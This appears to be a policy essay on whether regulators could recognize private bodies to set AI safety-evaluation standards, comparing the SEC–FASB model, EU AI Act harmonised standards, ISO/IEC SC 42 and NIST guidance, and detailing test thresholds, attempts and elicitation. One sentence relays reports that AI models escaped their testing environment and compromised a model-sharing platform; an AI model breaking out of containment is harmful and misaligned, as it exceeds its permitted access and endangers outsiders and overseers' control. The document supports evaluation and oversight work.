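# Delegating AI Evaluation Standards to Private Bodies That Regulators Recognize

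## What it means to recognize a private standard setter

A technical standard is a shared written rule for how to make, measure or report something. Private organisations write thousands of them, on everything from screw threads to bank transfers, and most remain optional. Recognition is the legal act by which a public authority gives effect to a private body's standards. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of US securities markets, has recognized the accounting standards of a private board for half a century, and companies that file accounts with the SEC must follow them. Recognition has a weaker effect under the EU's AI Act. A company that follows a recognized European standard is legally presumed to comply with the law, but it may also try to show compliance by other means.

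The question for AI is whether the same approach could work for safety evaluations. These test whether a model has capabilities or tendencies that could cause serious harm, or how well its safeguards work. Developers still largely decide how to run and score these tests and what results should delay a release. Several US proposals from 2026 would have a private body write those rules under government supervision.

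### Five jobs

"AI auditing" can refer to at least five jobs, and people who argue about who should do it often mean different ones. A standard setter writes the standard. A tester runs the questions, simulated attacks or trials with human volunteers and records what happened. An auditor examines the developer's records and procedures to see whether the company did what it reported. A certifier attests that a model or a company meets the standard. An enforcer imposes fines, issues orders or bars access to the market. Standards professionals group testing, auditing and certifying under the term conformity assessment. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) also lists inspection and accreditation, which is the approval of certifiers, under that term.

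In accounting, different organizations write the standard, measure against it, check the result and enforce the standard. Suppose a software company sells a three-year subscription for $300 and collects the money on the first day. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private board that the SEC recognizes, wrote the rule for when a sale counts as revenue. Under that rule, the company will normally book about $100 a year instead of $300 at once. FASB never sees the company's contracts and cannot fine anyone. The company does the measuring by applying the rule to its own contracts, and its managers certify the result. An independent audit firm, which the company pays, examines the books and signs an opinion on whether the accounts follow the standards. If the company booked all $300 in the first year to make its results look better, the SEC could take it to court.

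The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal, supervises audit firms. It registers, inspects and disciplines them and writes auditing standards, all under SEC oversight, according to *Financial Assurance* (2024), an analysis by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency. Accounting therefore has two sets of standards, FASB's on what the accounts must show and the PCAOB's on how auditors must check them. Standards for AI safety evaluations would probably have to cover both. NTIA judged the accounting system "relatively effective" and worth exploring as a model for AI. Some of the strongest praise it received came from PwC, one of the largest audit firms, which would be able to sell AI audits under such a system.

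In AI, these jobs are still not well separated. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that safety claims rest entirely on tests run by the companies themselves or by outside assessors they choose. This is a fair description of the usual case, but "entirely" is too strong because the US government publishes some assessments of its own.

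A project from October 2026 partly separated the government's job from the private company's. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. It developed the test with a government centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose the subject, and Scale built the questions and ran about 30 models through them. Scale's head of policy said that the policy decisions had to stay with the government. The best models answered about 67% of the questions accurately, and most models answered questions even after flagging them as potentially dangerous. Like any test, DualChem leaves open what a developer should do about such a result. An evaluation standard could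 settle this by requiring developers to add safeguards or delay a release when a model gets a given result.

### Why regulators hand over the drafting

The oldest reason for recognizing a private standard setter is that private parties know more and can pay for the work. When FASB began in 1973, the SEC concluded that the private sector's expertise and resources would benefit investors, and it repeated that reasoning in its *Commission Statement of Policy Reaffirming the Status of the FASB* (2003). The reasoning applies fairly well to AI, because the people who know how to uncover a model's hidden capabilities mostly work for developers or a few specialist testers, and a government that wants to hire them has to bid against those employers.

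Speed is the second attraction. Presenters at the workshops behind *Repurposing the Wheel* said that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator, makes rules through a seven-stage process that can take 10 to 12 years. That explains why a regulator facing a technology that changes every few months would look for an alternative, though the figure is a practitioners' estimate for one agency and doesn't show that private committees are quick.

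Private standards also cross borders more easily than regulations do. An agency has authority only within its own jurisdiction, but a committee with members from dozens of countries can write one standard that all of them adopt. Agreements between the European and international standards organisations allow the European bodies to adopt an international standard in full, and the European Commission prefers to build on international standards where they fit the law.

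Delegation also carries three risks. One is capture, in which rules gradually shift towards the interests of those they govern and away from the public purpose. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely when innovation is fast, the industry knows far more than its regulator, and resources are concentrated in a few firms. All three conditions hold for frontier AI. Delegation doesn't create them, though, and an agency that wrote the rules itself would face the same firms with the same advantages.

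The second concern is weak accountability. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) describe a "democratic deficit": many choices that look technical are choices about values, and the private actors who make them do not answer to voters. For example, no measurement can settle how much extra help to a would-be poisoner is too much. Clark co-founded the AI developer Anthropic, so the concern is not confined to industry's critics. In Europe, it has reached the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, whose office investigates maladministration in EU institutions. She pressed the European Commission over how openly the standards organisations work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

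The third risk is that a citizen or a small company may have to buy a rule before reading it, because many standards bodies fund themselves partly by selling their texts. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that professional organisations set up funds to help people pay for access to AI standards. Such funds would help with the cost, but the standards would still be behind a paywall.

### Four systems

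The SEC's recognition of FASB is the most complete example. The SEC has treated FASB's standards as authoritative since 1973. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 set criteria for standard setters, and in 2003 the SEC found that FASB met them. At that time the board had seven members, all full-time employees of its parent, the Financial Accounting Foundation. The foundation's trustees appoint members for five-year terms, renewable once. Before 2002, FASB was funded by publication sales and by contributions that came mostly from accountants, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Richard C. Adkerson Gallery*. Since then, the law has provided for an annual accounting support fee, reviewed by the SEC, on companies that issue securities. The SEC also keeps the power to write accounting standards itself, and in 2003 it said it had only rarely refused one of FASB's.

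CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, set up a joint technical committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. It drafts standards for the AI Act, and experts from industry, academia and civil society join it through their national standards bodies. The European Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Its officials attend the meetings but do not draft. The Commission reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Anyone who follows the standard then benefits from the presumption of conformity. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that, compared with earlier EU frameworks, the AI Act relies unusually heavily on standards and codes of practice, which industry helps to shape. The standards in preparation cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.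 They do not cover general-purpose models, the kind behind the leading chatbots, which matter most for safety evaluations. Those models come under a separate voluntary code of practice, and following it brings no presumption of conformity.

ISO/IEC SC 42 is the AI subcommittee of the two main international standards organisations, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It was created in 2017 and first met in April 2018. National standards bodies vote in it, and the American one runs its secretariat. Its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, defines SC 42's scope to include the testing of AI systems. No regulator oversees SC 42, and its standards have legal force only where another authority adopts them. The best-known failure of adoption involves ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard, which sets requirements for an organisation's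 procedures and records rather than a test that a product must pass. The European Commission concluded that the standard's goals and definitions did not match the quality management that the AI Act requires, and asked CEN and CENELEC for a new one.

NIST, an agency of the US Commerce Department, serves here as a public comparison case. Its staff write guidance on AI testing that nobody has to follow. The centre responsible for this work began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 was called CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the centre's tasks voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and help for industry in developing voluntary standards. The centre has also published an assessment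 of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. It therefore helps write the guidance and does some of the testing, two jobs that the accounting system keeps separate. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft open for public comment until February 2027, covers how to measure uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could already do.

### A definition of capture that evidence can refute

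*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines "capture" more strictly than common usage, which applies the word to almost any rule that an industry likes. Under its definition, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interest. Someone who alleges capture should therefore give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, demonstrate that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and produce evidence that the industry sought the move and plausibly caused a good part of it.

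Much of the familiar evidence fails this test. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission could be made "of great use to the railroads". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured their regulator. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one man with a stake in the outcome predicted. Counting how many board members came from industry can lead to the same mistake. By mid-2012, 18 of the 43 people who had served on FASB, and all but one of its chairmen, had come directly from public accounting firms, according to the SEC Historical Society. These figures are a good reason to look closely, but they don't show which way any standard moved, and accounting firms do not always want what the companies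 they audit want.

Whether a standard has been captured depends on whose interests shaped the changes to its text, and on the baseline used for comparison. If a first draft requires outside testing before a model's release, and the final version lets the developer do its own testing afterwards, the change favours developers. The case for capture is strong if the comment letters and minutes show that developers pushed for the change over the objections of independent testers, but weak if the testers themselves said that they could not do the work in time.

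An earlier draft is a poor baseline, though, when industry experts wrote that draft too, because comparing the texts then shows no shift. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, proposes using the purpose that legislators wrote into the statute. This fits recognition fairly well, since a regulator recognizes a standard to carry out a particular law, such as investor protection law for FASB or the AI Act for JTC 21. It works less well where the law is vague. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a standard that sets a low number may violate that requirement or be a fair reading of it.

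The requirement of intent is also hard to apply to committee work. A firm that sends six engineers to every meeting may tilt a text without planning to, because its habits become everyone's defaults. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test will miss some real cases, and think that false alarms are currently the more common error. For standards, it seems sensible to insist on evidence that the firms' participation changed the text, but to require less proof that they planned it.

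Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when special interests reduce the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than it would be with none, and strong when the public would be better off if the rules were scrapped or entirely replaced. A regulator should repair a recognized body's procedures or funding if it finds weak capture, and has a reason to withdraw recognition if it finds strong capture.

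Politicians can also influence a text, and this is best considered separately. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed agencies towards the term "super intelligence". NIST's *Super intelligence* says the agency is rewriting its communications accordingly, which is why a draft about AI uplift now has "SI" in its title. The new term probably changes no test, but it entered a technical document by presidential order, regardless of what developers thought of it. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a more serious report from the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, closer to its decisions on AI.

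Industry pressure and political pressure require different remedies. Sarbanes-Oxley bars recent associates of accounting firms from forming a majority of a recognized standard setter's trustees, but a rule of that kind does not stop a president from applying pressure. Keeping politicians at a distance can leave industry as the standard setter's only outside influence. Sometimes outsiders cannot tell the two kinds of pressure apart. According to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), China's market regulator told reporters that it had led the development of 78 international AI standards, including 29 foundational ones on which it worked with leading companies and research institutions. Readers cannot tell from the count whether the state or the companies shaped those standards.

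Whether a regulator could trust a private body with AI safety evaluations therefore depends on details that the word "recognized" leaves open. These include how a private standard acquires legal force, whether the regulator can refuse it, and what it must specify before it constrains a developer. Much also depends on who drafts the standard, who votes on it and who pays, and on whether a committee can finish it before the models it describes are obsolete. The record of older standard setters shows how firms have shifted standards in their favour, and what governments and courts could do about it afterwards. Judging the rival American designs, a single national body or several licensed competitors, requires those answers, as does saying which independence and funding rules have evidence behind them.

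## How a private standard acquires legal force

The SEC recognizes a standard-setting body, while the European Commission recognizes individual standards. Once the SEC had accepted FASB as a standard setter, each accounting standard the board issued became binding on companies unless the SEC objected. A European standard has no effect under the AI Act until the Commission has assessed it and published a decision naming it. ISO/IEC standards and NIST guidance start with no recognition, and gain legal weight only when a law or contract incorporates them or a court relies on them.

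### Accounting: recognizing a board

In the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, Congress gave the SEC the power to prescribe how companies prepare the accounts they file. The SEC relied on private rules instead of writing a full set itself. In 1938 it announced that it would presume accounts misleading if they used accounting principles without "substantial authoritative support", even if the company disclosed the problem in a footnote. The SEC settled whose support counted in 1973, when it stated in Accounting Series Release No. 150 that FASB's standards had that support and practices contrary to them did not. These two announcements made a private board's standards compulsory without a new statute.

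Congress put the arrangement into law in 2002. Section 108 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act allows the SEC to recognize a body's accounting principles as "generally accepted" if the body meets five conditions, which the SEC (2003) listed when it applied them to FASB:

- It is a private entity.
- It has a board of trustees serving in the public interest, and most of the trustees have had no association with a registered accounting firm during their service or the two years before it.
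- Its money comes from the accounting support fee.
- It has procedures for promptly considering, by majority vote, the changes that new accounting issues and business practices make necessary.
- When it adopts standards, it considers the need to keep them current and how far convergence with international standards would serve the public and investors.

The SEC must also find that the body can help it carry out the securities laws, which means at least that the body can improve financial reporting and investor protection.

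Nearly all of these conditions concern how the body is organized and run, and none requires the SEC to approve a particular accounting standard before it takes effect. The independence condition applies only to the trustees, who appoint the board, and not to the board members who vote on standards. It also restricts only people from audit firms, so people from the companies whose accounts the standards govern face no limit. If a legislature copied section 108 into an AI law and changed only "accounting firm" to "evaluation firm", the law would stop evaluation firms from dominating the trustees but would let AI developers do so.

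The SEC recognized FASB under the new law in a policy statement on 25 April 2003. Because a policy statement is not a formal rule, the SEC did not have to invite public comment first. The law allowed only a recognized body to collect the support fee, but a body needed that funding to qualify for recognition, so the SEC recognized FASB "in anticipation" that the money would follow. A new AI standard setter that depended on a statutory fee would face the same problem in its first year. The law creating it could solve this with a start-up grant or provisional recognition.

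The Act does not limit how many bodies the SEC may recognize, but the SEC has recognized only FASB under section 108. The SEC also committed to revising its statement if FASB stopped meeting the conditions.

The standards have legal effect on a company through Rule 4-01 of Regulation S-X, the SEC's rulebook for financial statements, which now contains the presumption from 1938. Suppose the software company with the three-year, $300 subscription books the whole amount in the first year and explains in a footnote what it did and why its managers think the method gives investors a truer picture. The SEC still presumes the accounts are misleading. Its staff also does not accept an audit opinion that is qualified for a departure from accepted principles, so the company has to redo its accounts unless the SEC has provided otherwise. The SEC has done so for foreign companies, which since 2007 have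 been allowed to file under the standards of the International Accounting Standards Board, a private body based in London, without reconciling their figures to FASB's standards.

### The AI Act: recognizing a text

In Europe, the process begins when the European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two standards bodies, to write standards. The current request, the *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), numbered C(2025) 3871, replaced one from 2023 that the Commission had written before the AI Act was final. CEN and CENELEC may refuse a request, but if they accept, they must follow detailed instructions about form. Each standard needs an annex, known as Annex Z, that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements. Drafters must separate the clauses that a company needs for legal compliance from the rest. If a standard covers a requirement only in part, the annex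 must list what is missing. A clause that only refers to another standard cannot count as covering a legal requirement.

The presumption of conformity depends on these instructions, bureaucratic as they look. Unless people can tell which clause serves which legal requirement, they can't know which requirements a company is presumed to meet by following the standard.

The European Commission's request also requires the standards to reflect the "state of the art", which it defines as technical capability that people in the field accept as good practice. This need not include scientific research still at an experimental stage, and many methods for finding a model's hidden capabilities are at that stage. A committee writing standards for safety evaluations under a similar request could reasonably leave these methods out, even if they were the best available.

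Committee JTC 21 then writes the text. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman's inquiry that seven of its officials were registered as observers in the committee, five of them from the unit that supervises compliance with the AI Act. The observers cannot vote, but they explain the law to the drafters and try to catch defects that would later prevent recognition. National standards bodies comment on the draft in a stage called the enquiry and then vote on the final version.

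Once CEN or CENELEC approves a standard, its members must adopt the text unchanged as a national standard. The members come from 34 countries, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye, which are outside the EU. Adoption adds the standard to each country's catalogue but gives companies no legal advantage under the AI Act.

That advantage depends on the Commission's assessment. Officials check whether the standard satisfies the legal requirements it claims to cover and follows the request. For the AI Act, the Commission decided to use its own staff, and in February 2025 about a dozen of them reviewed all the drafts as they then stood. The Commission says it has no power to interfere with technical content if the committee has followed the proper procedure and the text matches the law. It can therefore refuse a standard but not rewrite it. If it refuses, it can send the committee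 back to work or, in some circumstances, adopt common specifications of its own.

When a standard passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal through a short decision. One that the European Commission (2026) adopted in February, for a standard on biobanks, which store biological samples, has an article giving the standard's number and title and another bringing the decision into force on the day of publication. It does not reproduce the standard. The presumption of conformity starts on the day of publication. The European Parliament or a member state can still object afterwards, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

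### What the presumption is worth

Under the text that legislators adopted in 2024, reproduced in the European Union's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, the presumption of conformity applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". The European Commission says this presumption moves the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity.

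A company that sells software for ranking job applicants might run its internal procedures according to a cited standard on quality management. A national authority that doubts those procedures can show that the company did not really follow the standard, which is fairly easy if the records are missing. Otherwise it has to show that the procedures break the law even though they match a text the Commission has approved, and few authorities will want to argue that. The presumption is rebuttable, but a company can usually rely on it. It does not protect the company if the software ranks women below equally qualified men, because the requirements on data and accuracy are separate and a quality management standard does not cover them.

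A company that does not follow the standard has to describe in its technical documentation what it did instead and be ready to convince the authority that this meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, providers of some biometric systems, such as software that identifies people from their faces, may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise, they must bring in an outside assessor. Although the standard is voluntary, following it in these cases saves a company a good deal of money and time, so most companies with a choice will probably do so.

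Article 40 covers the obligations of companies that provide general-purpose models, as well as high-risk systems. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable models must evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. A harmonised standard for safety evaluations could therefore confer a presumption of conformity with that duty without any change in the law. The first step, a request for such a standard, is still missing, because C(2025) 3871 covers only high-risk systems. Until such a standard exists, a provider can rely on the code of practice to show that it complies, or else must demonstrate that its own approach is adequate.

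### EN 18286 from enquiry to citation

EN 18286:2026, on the quality management systems of AI providers, is the first standard to have travelled the whole route.

CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry that reproduces part of the draft, dates the enquiry version to October 2025. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, gives the day as 30 October. According to the software vendor Lumenova AI (2025, since updated), the enquiry closed on 22 January 2026.

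Sources disagree about when CEN and CENELEC approved the text. According to the catalogue entry, the approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) also puts the approval in June. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, gives 12 July, as does Lumenova AI. Both dates may well be right, because CEN and CENELEC normally ratify a standard some weeks after voting closes. BSI, the British national standards body, reported the publication on 24 July in *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026).

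The Commission's Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 then appeared in the Official Journal, and the standard became applicable under the AI Act on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, a report on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es, says the Commission announced the citation five days later. The process took just under a year from enquiry to citation, excluding the time spent drafting.

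Publication alone does little to give a standard legal force. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* promoted the new standard as "the first harmonized European standard for the AI Act" and told companies that it gave them a clearer way to demonstrate conformity. But a company that bought the standard in July and followed every clause would have had no presumption of conformity until the middle of October.

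The presumption is still narrow. Lumenova AI reports that the annex to EN 18286 lists only two provisions as covered: Article 17(1), on quality management, and the first sentence of Article 11(1), on technical documentation. In the 2024 text of the Act, Article 40 applied the presumption for high-risk systems to the requirements in Section 2 of the relevant chapter (Articles 8 to 15), but Article 17 is in Section 3. Read literally, the 2024 text gave a company the presumption for a sentence about documentation but not for quality management, the subject of the standard. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, so whether a company can rely on EN 18286 for Article 17 depends on the amended article and the exact terms of the October decision.

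The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, came into force on 27 July and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. Companies therefore gained the first presumption of conformity under the Act before they had to meet the corresponding duty.

### International standards

An ISO or IEC standard can gain legal force when a government writes it into a law, a regional body adopts it, or the parties to a contract agree to follow it.

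The biobank standard went through the second of these channels. ISO published it in 2018, and the European organisations adopted it as EN ISO 20387 in 2020 and amended it in 2024. European law attached a presumption to it only when the Commission cited it in February 2026.

For AI standards, the European Commission adds the condition that CEN and CENELEC may base harmonised standards on international ones only if these are compatible with the definitions, objectives and obligations of the AI Act and with "Union values and principles". ISO/IEC 42001 did not meet that condition, but the draft European standard, EN 18286, still uses much of the international vocabulary. It takes its definitions of "audit", "competence", "conformity" and other management terms, with occasional changes, from the drafting rules that ISO and IEC use for their own standards. An annex matches its clauses to those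 of ISO/IEC 42001. A company certified to the international standard can therefore reuse some of its paperwork, but the certificate does not give it a presumption of conformity under the Act.

Contracts are the quickest way to give a private standard legal force. A bank that buys a customer-service chatbot can require the supplier to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and the supplier may be in breach if it loses the certificate. But the contract binds only the bank and the supplier, so anyone else harmed by the supplier's poor testing will usually have no claim under it.

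Trade law pushes governments towards international standards. Under Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a member must base any mandatory technical rule on the relevant international standard, if one exists, unless that standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Under Article 2.5, if a rule follows the international standard and pursues a legitimate aim such as safety, other members must presume that it does not create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, although they may try to prove otherwise.

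Governments have lost trade cases for departing from international standards. The EU once allowed only one species of fish, *Sardina pilchardus*, to be sold as "sardines". An international food standard allowed the name for other species if the label added, for example, the country of origin. Peru, which exports a different species, complained to the WTO and won in 2002. The WTO's judges held that Peru had to prove that the international standard was effective and appropriate, and that Peru had done so.

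If SC 42 published a standard for safety evaluations, a country that required a different test might face a similar complaint, though the threat is limited. Its government could argue that the international test does not measure the danger the country wants to prevent, which is plausible when the standard is several years older than the models. The agreement also covers goods, not services. It clearly applies to a robot with AI inside it, but a chatbot used over the internet looks more like a service, and the WTO's rules on services give international standards a smaller role. Because the agreement binds only governments, a developer cannot invoke it directly against a regulator and would have to persuade its own government to bring a case.

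### NIST guidance and the American preference for private standards

Other authorities have repeatedly turned NIST's voluntary guidance into obligations, most clearly through federal purchasing. The US Defense Department's contracts require suppliers that handle certain sensitive information to apply NIST Special Publication 800-171, a list of security controls. A supplier that says it complies when it does not can be sued for fraud. In 2024, Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million to settle the Justice Department's allegations that it had failed to meet such cybersecurity requirements. A government that buys AI models could likewise use its contracts to require developers to report safety evaluations, but this would give it no new power over developers that do not sell to it.

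Some states instead offer a legal defence, usually called a safe harbour, to companies that follow a recognized standard. Since 2018 Ohio has given a company sued over a data breach a defence if its security programme reasonably conforms to one of several listed frameworks, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives a similar defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or another recognized framework. Neither law requires a company to follow NIST, but a company that follows none of the recognized frameworks cannot use the defence.

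This kind of recognition takes legislators little work, which is also its weakness. The NIST documents list what organisations should consider but leave much of the decision to them. It is hard to say when a company has "substantially" complied with guidance to consider a risk, and a court will have to decide this after something has gone wrong. The Texas law also refers to the latest version of the profile, so NIST can change the content of a legal defence in Texas by revising a voluntary document.

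Courts can give weight to guidance even where no statute mentions it. In a negligence suit against a company, either side may offer a published standard as evidence of what a careful company does, though that evidence rarely decides the case alone. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although most other tugs had none either. An AI developer could similarly lose even if it followed common industry practice. It could also depart from NIST guidance and still win if its own tests were at least as careful.

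The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 (NTTAA) directs federal agencies to use technical standards from private voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies, unless this would break the law or be impractical. An agency that writes its own standard instead must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies. OMB's Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, contains the detailed instructions.

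An agency usually makes a private standard binding through incorporation by reference. After inviting public comment, it names the standard in a regulation, and companies must then follow the standard as if the agency had written it. The regulation covers only the edition it names, so if the private body later improves the standard, the old edition remains law until the agency amends the regulation. New standards from the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) don't require such an amendment.

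The preference for private standards guides where agencies look for technical rules but gives them no new authority, so it has an effect only where Congress has already authorized an agency to regulate or buy something. A company cannot use the circular to compel an agency to act, because the circular creates no rights enforceable in court.

Circular A-119 also favours voluntary consensus bodies, which must have openness, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and decisions by consensus, meaning general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. FASB would probably not qualify, because a small appointed board decides by majority vote, although outsiders can comment on its drafts. It does not need to qualify, because section 108 gives it a separate legal basis. An AI standard setter on FASB's model would need its own statute. Without one, an agency might have to prefer a standard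 from an open industry committee, even if the independent board's standard was better.

### What happens to a firm that departs

The routes differ most for a developer that believes its own test is better than the standard one. A system like FASB's would still require that developer to use the standard test. Uniformity is useful in accounting because investors cannot compare companies that each measure revenue in their own way. Regulators and the public have a similar reason to want comparable results from safety evaluations. But evaluation methods improve faster than revenue accounting, and a compulsory test could keep developers on an old method after researchers had found its faults.

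The European system allows a developer to use a better test than the one in the standard, but this makes the authority's job harder. The authority must judge whether the developer's method is as good as the standard's, and the developer knows far more about the model. A legislature could make the standard's reporting rules compulsory, so that outsiders can compare results, and give developers who follow its test methods only a presumption of compliance.

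| Route | How strongly it binds a firm | What a firm must show if it departs |
|---|---|---|
| FASB standard, under SEC recognition | Compulsory for companies that file accounts under US standards | That the SEC has allowed the departure; explaining it in a footnote is not enough |
| Harmonised standard cited under the AI Act | Optional, but following it brings a presumption of conformity | That its own method meets the Act's requirements; some biometric systems also need an outside assessor |
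| Private standard that a US agency has incorporated into a regulation | Compulsory, in the edition that the regulation names | That the regulation permits an alternative or the agency has granted an exemption |
| ISO/IEC standard with no adoption | Not binding | Nothing |
| ISO/IEC standard in a contract | Binding between the parties | That the customer agreed to the change; otherwise the firm may be in breach |
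| NIST guidance with no adoption | Not binding | Nothing to a regulator; in a negligence case, that it took reasonable care |
| NIST guidance in a federal contract | Binding on the contractor | That the contract or the agency permits the departure |
| NIST guidance in a state safe harbour | Optional, but following it supports a legal defence | That it complied with another framework the statute accepts, or that it has a different defence |

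## What a standard for AI safety evaluations has to specify

If an evaluation standard requires developers to test for a dangerous capability but omits the details that determine the score, the people who run the test can decide its result, even when a legislature has made the standard compulsory. A standard has to specify at least ten details: the harm, the tasks, how hard testers try to draw out the capability, the number of attempts, whether safeguards are on or off, the threshold, the treatment of statistical uncertainty, which test items stay hidden, what the developer reports, and what triggers a retest.

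### One score, several verdicts

A hypothetical example shows how much these details matter. Suppose a standard requires extra safeguards before release if a model can solve more than 25% of a set of tasks that involve breaking into computer networks. Testers give a model 60 tasks and one attempt at each. The model solves 12, or 20%, and passes.

Those 60 tasks are a sample of the break-ins an attacker might try, and a different 60 would probably have given a different score. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. The Wilson method, a common choice for percentages, gives an interval here of about 12% to 32%. The model passes if the standard applies the 25% limit to the score, but fails if it applies the limit to the upper end of the interval.

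Under the stricter rule, a model can solve at most 8 of the 60 tasks and still pass, compared with 15 under the lenient one. A drafter could also write that a model fails only when the lower end of its interval is above 25%, in which case a model that solved 21 tasks would pass. All three rules use the same limit, but under the strictest the developer must show that the model is below it, while under the loosest the regulator must show that the model is above it.

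More tasks would narrow the interval, but if the model kept scoring 20%, testers would need about 290 to bring the upper end down to 25%. Realistic break-ins are expensive to build, so a developer whose model really is below the limit could fairly object to a strict rule combined with a short test.

The number of attempts can change the result even more. If every task is equally hard for the model, and it has an independent 20% chance of success on each attempt, its chance of solving a given task at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Even two attempts give 36%, which is over the limit. A model that always solves the same 12 tasks and never solves the other 48 also scores 20% on one attempt, but it will still score 20% after ten. Real models fall between these two cases, so testers have to run the extra attempts instead of calculating the result.

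NIST's February 2026 report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* offers a way to separate these cases, using statistical models that estimate how difficult each test item is and how much each cause contributes to the variation in scores. NIST tried the approach on 22 frontier AI models and three popular benchmarks, and found that it measured uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods.

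The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the harm. A hacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked and easily try again, so ten attempts, or a hundred, may describe the danger better than one. Someone following instructions for a poison may have no safe way to tell a good answer from a bad one, so the first answer matters more. Evaluators call the share of tasks solved within *k* attempts "pass@k". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' practices with the EU code of practice, records pass@5 results in some tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In the invented example, five independent attempts would raise the success rate from 20% to 67%, so a standard that sets a 25% limit also has to specify the number of attempts.

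### Building and running the test

A standard has to name the harm narrowly enough for testers to know what tests to build. "Cyber risk", for example, includes finding unknown flaws in software, exploiting known ones and running an intrusion from start to finish, and a model may be good at one of these and poor at another. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, published guidance on this in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guidance tells evaluators to define the ability they want to measure before they run any tests, and to justify their tasks by that definition. It also warns that automatic grading encourages evaluators to test whatever a machine can easily score. A machine can easily grade a multiple-choice quiz on virology, for instance, but the quiz doesn't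 measure the laboratory skills needed to grow a virus.

Testers also need to know which tools the model may use. A model with internet access may look up the answers, but a test without it may understate what an attacker with an ordinary connection could do. Tests can also endanger outsiders. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A standard for tests of hacking ability therefore needs rules on containment as well as scoring.

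Elicitation means drawing out a model's capabilities. Testers rewrite the prompts, add tools, let the model reason for longer or train it further on similar tasks. A developer that hopes for a low score has little reason to do this well. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) therefore requires developers to match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model. But the developer describes those people in its own risk scenarios, so it can reduce the effort required by describing a teenager instead of a criminal gang.

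The code is more exact about protecting models from theft, where it defines one class of attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. An evaluation standard could define the assumed misuser in the same way, so that different testers would know how much effort to make.

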